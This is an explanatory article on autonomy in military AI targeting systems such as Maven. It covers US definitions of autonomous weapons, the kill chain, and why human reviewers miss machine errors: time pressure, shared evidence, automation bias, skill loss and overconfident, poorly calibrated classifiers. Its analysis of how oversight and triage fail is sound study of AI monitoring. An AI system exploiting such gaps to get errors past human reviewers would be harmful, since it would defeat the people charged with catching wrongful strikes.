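# Autonomy in military AI and why people miss the machine's errors

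## What is autonomy in a military AI system, and who is meant to catch its mistakes?

Autonomy in a military AI system is how much the system does without a person deciding or approving each step. Armed forces use AI to sort surveillance footage, write intelligence reports, recommend targets and, in some weapons, select and strike targets without a person approving each one. Commanders and operators remain answerable for the results, so most arrangements include a reviewer who is supposed to check the system's output before or while it takes effect. The reviewer's job gets harder as the system does more by itself.

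In a hypothetical case, an analyst in a headquarters is watching drone video of farmland. Software has drawn a yellow box around a truck and labelled it a mobile rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91. A clock beside the box is counting down the ninety seconds until the truck reaches a village and the chance to strike is gone. The truck is actually carrying irrigation pipes, but a rack of pipes looks much like a rack of launch tubes from above, so the software mislabelled it and the analyst can't tell. She doesn't know how often the software is right about trucks in this district when the score is 0.91. She will probably lose the target if she asks for a look from a second sensor, and if she approves the strike, the record will show that a human made the decision.

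### Autonomy belongs to tasks

A designer can give a person or a machine each of the tasks in an attack: finding an object in a video, naming it, following it, deciding that it should be attacked, choosing a weapon and steering the weapon. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole machine is autonomous. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how early Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by themselves, matching stored terrain maps to the ground below. These missiles had a good deal of autonomy in navigation but none in the choice of target.

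The same paper mentions two air-defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, the land-based Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both had rule-based software with a mode that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. The crew decides whether to turn this mode on and leave it on, and watches the system while it runs.

The Maven Smart System, by contrast, is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. According to Lawfare, it began when an official paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Project Maven formally began in April 2017. The present platform, built by the data company Palantir, is far larger. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does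 It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live video, and people validate the labels. In the same interface, a user can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Large language models in the platform answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action.

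Maven's appeal is speed. CSIS credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an Army corps using Maven in 2022 needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. The smaller staff leaves far fewer people who might notice that a truck looks wrong.

Drones that pick their own targets are at the most autonomous end of the scale. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that searches an area and destroys itself when it hits a target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

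| Task | Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Maven Smart System | V2U drone, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and label an object | Machine | Machine, with a person validating | Machine |
| Choose what to attack | Machine | Person, often from machine detections | Machine |
| Order the attack | Machine, once the crew has enabled the mode | Person | Machine |
| Stop an attack under way | Crew, if there is time | Depends on the weapon | Nobody, without a radio link |

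A system's place in such a table can change even if its hardware doesn't. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator, and its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A different order from the commander, or a different setting, would turn the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon.

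### The Pentagon's definitions

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The most influential national definition is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). It classifies weapons by what the operator does, with little regard for how advanced the technology is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that attacks radar transmitters, therefore arguably qualifies as autonomous, while a much more advanced modern drone may not.

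Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The department includes weapons whose operators can override them, which it calls operator-supervised. So a Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even with a full crew at the console.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The operator must make the selection, but the machine can detect, track and identify objects, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the targets already selected, time the shot and home in on the target at the end.

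The department accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a class of target, such as a model of tank. Just Security tests this distinction with the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the directive does not make clear whether they are attacking the group that the commander chose or choosing targets themselves. A 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the wording may change.

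The department also defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or things that the commander or operator never meant to hit, including excessive collateral damage. A missile that veers off toward the wrong aircraft fits this definition. The pipe truck fits less well, because the analyst did intend to hit that truck, but only after the software misidentified it and she accepted the error.

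### From sensor to strike

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. For planned air strikes, US doctrine spreads the work over 72 hours, in overlapping stages that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. Commanders first set their objectives. Between 60 and 36 hours before the strikes, staff develop targets by gathering evidence about what a place or object is, nominating it and ranking it against others on a joint list. Planners then match each target to a weapon and an aircraft, and about 18 hours before the strikes they start writing the order that tells every crew what to fly. After the attack, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, comparing imagery and reports with the intended effect. Their findings inform the next target list.

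Three days is too long for targets that turn up unexpectedly, such as a truck on the move. These go through a faster procedure, dynamic targeting, which covers much the same questions with far less time for each. Traditionally it could handle only a small number of targets, because commanders kept few aircraft in reserve for it. AI removes some of the other limits. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days "into seconds".

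Slow procedures with large staffs have produced terrible mistakes too. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) drew public attention to a Pentagon manual on target development, which warns that careless checking can do strategic harm. A fair assessment of an AI-assisted process therefore compares it with the older process, whose own error rate is seldom known.

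### Where a person could catch the error

People have a chance to catch a machine's mistake during design and testing, when they approve an action, and while the action is going on.

Before anyone uses a system, testers can run it on cases whose answers they already know. The Department of Defense requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt, and it also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons. Testers have time that nobody later in the process has, but they work with error rates over many cases, not with a real target in front of them. They will learn how the system handles pipe trucks only if somebody thought to include them in the tests.

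The analyst works at the approval stage, usually with a commander and often a military lawyer. People at this stage do look at individual cases, but mostly through what the software has prepared. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options using only the aircraft already overhead. The new option uses a munition with a larger blast, and the officers must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

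In that story, the officers still make the decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting" the kill chain and AI "controlling" it (*AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*). By that test, the software in the story is plainly support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the test misses something, because such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The officers would hardly consider a target that the software ranked 40th or never listed. They add that Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems. Their point seems right as far as it goes, though a human staff officer who prepares a shortlist for a general has the same kind of influence, except that the general can question the officer about it.

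An operator may be able to call off an attack while it is happening. This supervisor is closest to the event and has the least time. Stopping the attack requires a working radio link, a display that shows the error, and enough time to notice it and respond. Damage assessment comes too late to save the truck, but it can reveal a pattern of errors if analysts check what the target was as well as whether the weapon hit it.

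The common "loop" terms describe these opportunities. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person who is watching stops it. With the human out of the loop, no person can intervene in time, so design and testing are the last chance to find a fault. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. The match is loose because the terms describe an arrangement that may not work in practice. For example, a supervisor with two seconds to react is officially on the loop but cannot intervene in time.

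US policy doesn't require a human in the loop, though public debate often assumes it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version never uses the phrase and does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version is the same in both respects. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many critics of autonomous weapons prefer "meaningful human control", which means that people should understand a weapon, direct it and be able to stop it well enough to answer for its effects. There is no agreed test for whether a weapon meets either standard.

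### What a score of 0.91 is

The label on the truck came from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It learned what a rocket launcher looks like from examples rather than from a written rule. Engineers collected thousands of images, called training data, and had people label each one "launcher" or "not launcher". The program converts an image into numbers and uses a very large set of adjustable values, called weights, to combine them into a single result, *z*. In the simplest design, a standard formula, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), then converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1.

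The weights start out random, so the scores are worthless at first. Training means showing the program a labelled image, measuring how far its score is from the human label, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the gap. After many rounds, the scores agree with most of the labels. Engineers then test the classifier on labelled images held back from training, to find out whether it has learned patterns that apply to new images or only fitted the examples.

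So 0.91 is the output of a calculation fitted to old pictures. It represents a 91 per cent chance only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of every hundred trucks it scores at about 0.91, about 91 should be launchers. Engineers can measure calibration on test images, but the result may not hold in a new region, season or war, where the trucks and the light differ from those in the training data. This difference is called distribution shift.

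Somebody must also choose a threshold, the score above which the software draws a box. Flagging a truck that is not a launcher is a false positive, and failing to flag one that is a launcher is a false negative. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. When launchers are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Suppose that 10,000 trucks cross the district and 100 of them are launchers, and that the classifier flags 90 per cent of the launchers and only 2 per cent of the other trucks. It will flag 90 launchers and 198 harmless trucks. More than two thirds of the yellow boxes are then wrong, even though the classifier labels about 98 per cent of all the trucks correctly.

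### When the reviewer goes wrong

False positives and false negatives are the machine's errors. Researchers call its users' errors errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the analyst approves the strike on the pipe truck. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the machine doesn't draw a box around a real launcher under a tarpaulin, and the analyst misses it because she doesn't search the image herself. When a person must approve each strike, a false positive does harm only if that person accepts it, but in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine's error alone can cause harm.

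Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the pace is fast. A single wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias by itself. If the software had been right about 99 of the last 100 trucks, the analyst could sensibly have trusted it on the next one and still hit the pipes. The bias can be seen in a pattern of many decisions, or in a single case where the reviewer set aside evidence on the screen that contradicted the label.

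People err in the other direction too. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even though it is correct, or more reliable than the alternative. An analyst who has just checked three false alarms may dismiss the fourth box, even though it contains a launcher. Calibration also describes what she needs, which is trust that matches the system's accuracy. To develop it, she would have to find out regularly, and soon after judging the boxes, which ones were right.

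## How does giving a machine more freedom to act weaken human oversight?

Engineers usually automate a task because a machine does it faster or better than people do, and then ask a person to check the machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), writing about process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation*, called the monitor's job "an impossible task". When a computer decides faster than its operator and takes more factors into account, the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, there is little reason to rely on that judgement to check it.

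People can still oversee a machine well in some jobs, because an answer can be hard to produce but easy to check. An analyst with a clear roadside photograph could reject the software's label for the pipe truck in a second, however the software arrived at it. Oversight weakens as reviewers lose the time, independent evidence, practice, and working link to the weapon that make checking easy.

### Less time and more decisions

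A deadline limits the time for a decision even when there is only one to make. An analyst who has ninety seconds to decide about a moving truck has to give up the slow checks first, such as calling a nearby unit. Software that finds the truck two minutes earlier can give her two more minutes to decide, but commanders can also use that time to strike sooner. Craig Jones, who lectures on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI has greatly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it.

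Someone supervising a weapon that acts unless stopped may have only a few seconds to intervene. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that supervision under such pressure turns into rubber-stamping. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon strikes, with exceptions for time-critical defences. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack on an obviously wrong target, but it is too short to find out what a truck is carrying.

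A long queue has the same effect as a deadline. Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work ten hours a day, for a total of 12,000 minutes. The software produces 1,000 recommendations a day, so the reviewers have 12 minutes for each. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, they miss 10 errors a day.

The headquarters then connects more sensors, and the software produces 10,000 recommendations of the same quality. Reviewers now have 1.2 minutes for each. If they catch only 40 per cent of the errors at that pace, they miss 300, which is thirty times as many as before, although output has grown only tenfold.

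| | 1,000 recommendations | 10,000, if reviewers still catch 80% | 10,000, if they catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each | 12 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 400 | 200 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 100 | 300 |

The extra volume multiplies the missed errors by ten, and the haste triples them again, because reviewers now miss 60 per cent of the errors instead of 20. If the reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, the share of approved recommendations that are wrong rises from about 1 per cent in the slow case to about 3 per cent in the fast one. To get back to 10 missed errors at the faster pace, the headquarters would need software that is wrong once in 600 recommendations instead of once in 20. Hiring 180 more reviewers would restore the 12 minutes but still leave 100 missed errors.

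The catch rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on the targets and the reviewers. But whatever the exact rates, if the error rate stays the same and reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they hurry, missed errors grow faster than output.

### Reported speed and staffing

Using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did the targeting work of 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed Maven for this purpose in a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The comparison measures efficiency, not how many wrong targets either group would have approved.

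Army leaders hope to go much further, to 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the same 20 people made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, the same 1.2 minutes as in the overloaded headquarters above. But the goal doesn't specify 20 people, and spreading the work over more units would allow more time for each decision.

The best-known figure from actual combat is the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war. Admiral Cooper called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that the count had passed 5,500 by 11 March. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives a total of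 more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These numbers count strikes, not reviews, so dividing them by 20 reviewers would not show how many reviews each person did. At a briefing transcribed in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine said that the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. People may therefore have examined many of the first day's targets without hurry. Time pressure probably mattered more later, as forces worked through the prepared list and turned to targets they had found during the war.

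Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions, but that does not tell us how long they had for each one. Former officials interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more mistakes as review time shrinks. It is unclear whether AI had any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

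Israel's figures show an even sharper change in volume. Tech Brew reports that, according to a former chief of staff of the Israeli armed forces, one AI system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. An army that had organised its checking around 50 targets a year would have to rebuild that process to give each new target the same attention.

### Less evidence of the reviewer's own

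Time to review a recommendation does little good if the reviewer has nothing to check it against. Before Maven, targeting staff moved information by hand between separate programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a video quoted by ABC 17 News that the work was spread over "about eight or nine systems". At each transfer, a person might notice that a grid reference didn't match a photograph, but might also copy the reference wrongly. Probasco describes the manual process as full of openings for error. A single platform removes the copying mistakes, but also the people who might have noticed a problem.

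The analyst at the end then reviews a finished product made up of a label, a score and a few selected images. If she checks the label against the same video from the same angle, she sees the same rack of tubes that misled the classifier, so her agreement adds very little evidence that the label is right. According to Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, oversight is plausible when people keep independent inputs but may be an illusion when they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

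Two checks together miss far fewer errors when they fail independently. If each misses one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred, but if both fail on the same images, they still miss one in ten. A second person looking at the same picture may therefore help much less than a radio intercept, or a map that shows a farm supplier at the end of the road.

People who do a job themselves also know things that no screen displays. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator in control remembers predictions and earlier decisions more than raw readings, and this knowledge takes time to build. An analyst who has followed a truck since dawn may have seen farm workers load it with pipes, while one who first sees it in a yellow box on a screen has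 to judge it from what the box shows.

### Attention and practice

Some supervisors have plenty of time and information but very little to do. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. If engineers add an alarm, someone still has to notice when it stops working, and operators who are made to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge thinks it would be a mistake to stage extra computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer.

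These experiments apply most directly to a crew watching an air-defence battery in automatic mode through a quiet night. They apply less directly to an analyst who judges a new box every 72 seconds, because she is busy all day and only the wrong boxes are rare. If the software gets one box in 1,000 wrong and she judges 500 a day, she will see an error about every other day, and may never learn that it was one.

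The reliable software is still a reasonable choice despite her inattention. With one error per 1,000, the 10,000 recommendations in the earlier example would contain only 10 errors, so even a reviewer who caught none of them would let through far fewer than 300. Her inattention becomes dangerous if conditions change, such as when the enemy starts disguising launchers as farm trucks and the error rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20. Months of experience have taught the reviewers that checking is a waste of time, so they have no reason to start again when errors become more common.

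Long reliance on a machine also weakens the skills that people need to take over from it. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct, so the output swings back and forth. These skills decline without use, so an expert who has only watched a screen for years may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn a process properly only by acting on it and seeing the results.

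The operator usually has to take over after something has gone wrong, when the task demands more skill than usual. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed indicators froze in bad weather and the autopilot disconnected. Within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly identified that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally at a safe height. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The crash shows how poorly even trained people can perform when they suddenly have to take over from a machine, but Scharre puts part of the blame on poor displays and opaque automation, so lost skill doesn't fully explain it.

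In targeting, the skills at risk are reading imagery and knowing what is normal in a district. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Analysts who trained before Maven are in a similar position to those operators. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) points out that laboratory tests of AI models don't measure the gradual loss of operators' skills. A headquarters could therefore buy software with excellent test results and discover the loss years later.

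Some evidence suggests that practised users do notice when a system gets worse. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco that they had seen an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed. They reported the drop, and the developers improved the algorithm. The soldiers were working with the developers in 90-day cycles of testing and feedback, which gave them practice, someone to report problems to, and probably more time than they would have in a war.

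### One error, many times

A reviewer who notices an error still needs a radio link to stop the machine, and an enemy will jam it. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards lost communications as the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a drone that needs approval for each strike is useless without a link. But losing the link also means that nobody can call the drone back. The enemy can partly control when this happens, and is likely to choose a moment when the fighting is intense and the situation confused.

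Scharre's main argument concerns a weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it can do when faulty before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast and how far it can strike, how much ammunition it carries, and how long it takes someone to notice the fault and act. He compares four weapons that attack radars. All four could use the same sensor and targeting program, and he supposes that the program mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

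The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. If it goes astray, the operator can decline to fire another. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that crashes into radar transmitters, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across something it will misidentify. Its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can destroy only one object.

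The other two weapons were hypothetical. A semi-autonomous drone would search as widely as the Harpy, but would radio controllers the target data, perhaps with an image, and wait for approval before firing each missile. A fully autonomous drone would fire by itself, return to base and fly again. If it had the same flaw, it could attack one wrong object after another until it ran out of missiles, on a flight that might last 8 to 24 hours.

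A person in the loop might well approve the first bad strike, but Scharre argues that the person can then see the result and refuse the next request. This works only if someone looks at the result in time. A controller who approves five strikes in a minute, before any damage report comes in, can repeat an error much as the autonomous drone would.

The problem grows when many weapons run the same software. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line, because of a fault that testing had missed. Fifty autonomous drones with four missiles each and a shared targeting flaw could make 200 wrong strikes. People also make terrible mistakes, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one. That protection is weaker when people use decision-support systems,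 because if 20 analysts all rely on one program's labels, they will start to make similar mistakes.

Scharre's argument gives a reason to expect autonomous weapons to make errors in clusters, but it doesn't establish that they would hit more wrong targets over a whole war. He accepts that they might fail less often than weapons under human control. Even then, clustering could make their errors more harmful, because ten mistaken strikes in one night during a tense standoff could start a war that ten spread over a year would not.

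### Machines that react to each other

The behaviour of several systems together is even harder to predict. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. US regulators concluded that one automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, and that high-frequency trading programs had reacted to the sale and to each other. Other researchers dispute the exact causes, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes from the episode that nobody can test competing algorithms together in advance, because competitors hide them from one another. Stock exchanges can now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority could do the same for two armies at war.

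Interactions between systems can also overwhelm a human supervisor within a single installation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems switched on within 13 seconds of the first fault. The operators faced about 2,000 alarms and took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong, although they made sense given the readings available.

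A targeting process can become this tightly connected if one program's output feeds directly into the next. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes a hypothetical chain in which a partly invented intelligence report shapes a target recommendation, a person approves it in seconds and a swarm of drones carries it out. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to question a report she has probably never seen in its original form, and each further link would make the source of the error harder to trace.

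### When automation frees attention

Automation can also help people catch errors by taking over routine work. Retired general Joseph Votel, who led US forces in the Middle East from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown that a target was wrong. In the Iran war, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to the Washington Institute. A crew that learns of a missile battery in time can give more attention to its mission.

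In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that machines should handle technical detail so that people can concentrate on larger choices, such as whether an attack is lawful. She thinks that merely putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security and can add to their workload. For example, US Navy F/A-18 pilots are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

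The catapult example is convincing because the task is narrow, each launch is much like the last, and the Navy finds out at once whether a launch succeeded. Identifying trucks has none of these advantages, and an enemy is trying to make it harder.

Experiments on pilots suggest that the benefit of automation depends on how busy people are. In one study that Bainbridge cites, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply than usual in abnormal weather but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think about it. These were small aviation studies from around 1980. They support giving automated help to an overloaded analyst more than to one who is coping well.

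For target review, the case for automation depends on whether the software can separate hard cases from easy ones. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers had 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 were wrong. If the software sets aside the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores and the reviewers approve the rest unchecked, they again have 12 minutes for each case in the hard pile and catch 80 per cent of the errors there. If that pile contains 400 of the 500 errors, they catch 320 and miss 180 in all, compared with 300 missed when they give every recommendation equal time. If the software's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the pile contains only about 50 errors, and the reviewers miss about 460. Sorting therefore reduces missed errors only if more than half of the errors end up in the hard pile. The pipe truck, with its score of 0.91, would probably have gone into the easy pile.

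Good sorting also needs people who know how to handle hard cases. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* notes that effective automation depends on skilled personnel and extensive infrastructure. A force that cuts its staff from 2,000 to 20 may lose the place where it trained those people.

Commanders also have to use the time the software saves them for checking. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with winning. A headquarters with that view would use any time its software saved to review more targets, leaving its analysts no more time than before for the difficult ones.

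## Why do a machine's errors look like correct answers?

When the software mislabels a pipe truck as a launcher, it draws the same yellow box and prints the same kind of score as it would for a real launcher. The analyst therefore has little on the screen to help her find the errors, and extra time helps her only if she spends it on the boxes that are wrong.

### An answer for every image

An ordinary classifier can only divide its confidence among the categories that its engineers gave it. Suppose they trained one on launchers, tanks and buses. For each image it calculates a raw score *z* for every category, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

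*p*(launcher) = e^(*z*launcher) / (e^(*z*launcher) + e^(*z*tank) + e^(*z*bus))

A truck carrying pipes might get raw scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for tank and 0 for bus. The launcher's share is then about 0.94. None of the three labels is right, but the formula divides all the confidence among them. The 0.94 means only that the truck resembles a launcher far more than it resembles a tank or a bus.

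Military classifiers will often meet types of target that their training left out. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that identifies targets in radar images, notes that this is inevitable because the available datasets cover few types. A simple safeguard is to reject any image whose highest score falls below a threshold. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that this works only if unfamiliar images get low scores.

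A machine's errors can look like correct answers because a neural network can report high confidence even when an input is unlike its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network gives some label a confidence close to 100% if the input lies far enough from the training data, in nearly any direction. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. Far enough out, an input that keeps moving in the same direction stays in one region, so the gaps between the labels' raw scores keep growing. Suppose a network mistakes a truck for a missile launcher, with raw scores of 4 for "launcher" and 1 and 0 for two other labels, which gives "launcher" a confidence of 0.94. If the scores doubled to 8,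 2 and 0, that confidence would rise above 0.99 without any new evidence.

The proof doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. But experiments in the same paper suggest that the problem occurs with images too. A network trained to sort small photographs of animals and vehicles into ten categories had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind. On photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the ten categories, it still averaged 0.80.

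Hein and his co-authors then retrained the network to give low confidence on random noise. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on its normal task. But on photographs from a hundred other everyday categories, the average stayed at 0.76. The pipe truck, an ordinary vehicle that shares its most visible part with a launcher, is much more like those everyday objects than like a house number.

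Software built to detect unfamiliar images has a similar weakness. *TriScore* (2026) compares several such detectors on small benchmark images from categories left out of training. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, TriScore and two other detectors also accepted about half of the unfamiliar ones.

However, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets that predictions often become more cautious as inputs get stranger. Strange inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so constants that don't depend on the input largely determine the prediction, which drifts towards the mix of labels in the training data. If half the training images showed launchers, a very strange image would get a score near 0.5. If 90 per cent of them did, it would get a score near 0.9, which is a confident prediction. In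 either case, the drift probably has little effect on the pipe truck's score, because the truck isn't strange enough.

### Measuring misplaced confidence

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score *p*,

P(label is correct | score = *p*) = *p*

Engineers can't test every possible score separately, so they sort the predictions into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its labels that are correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

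ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here *n* is the number of predictions in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose analysts check 400 boxes on the ground and find the following.

| Group | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scores | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Higher scores | 300 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is (100/400 × 0.05) + (300/400 × 0.20), or about 0.16. Most of it comes from the boxes with higher scores, which an analyst is least likely to question.

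A low ECE is only partly reassuring, because it describes averages. Suppose the software gives a score of 0.90 to 50 truck detections in the desert and 50 on farmland. If all the desert detections but only 40 of the farmland ones are correct, the software is perfectly calibrated over the hundred. But the analyst who covers the farmland sees one wrong detection in five, each with a score of 0.90.

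Calibration can also get much worse when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models, about half of them built for satellite or aerial pictures, on civilian tasks such as classifying land use. On clear images the models were right 84 per cent of the time on average and fairly well calibrated. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, accuracy fell to 15 per cent and the models were overconfident, with calibration errors between 0.32 and 0.82. The models with the best calibration on clear images were not reliably the best under cloud. A buyer would have had trouble anticipating this, because none of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that the team audited reported calibration.

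These results count against sending only cases with low confidence scores to human reviewers. Lehmann and colleagues found that withholding the least confident predictions did not remove the confident errors. Under heavy cloud, reviewers would not have checked most of the wrong labels.

Some newer models do better. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image models are slightly underconfident on familiar photographs. When the researchers degraded the photographs, the models' accuracy fell towards their stated confidence, so their calibration improved. But this pattern did not hold reliably for medical images, where data are scarcer and less balanced, as they are likely to be in war. Adjusting confidence scores to fit familiar photographs also made one model's calibration worse on severely degraded ones.

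The size of the change from the training data matters too. In tests that *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes, models trained on photographs had calibration errors above 55 per cent on sketches of the same kinds of object. A new correction method often brought the error below 15 per cent.

### Mistakes that no person would make

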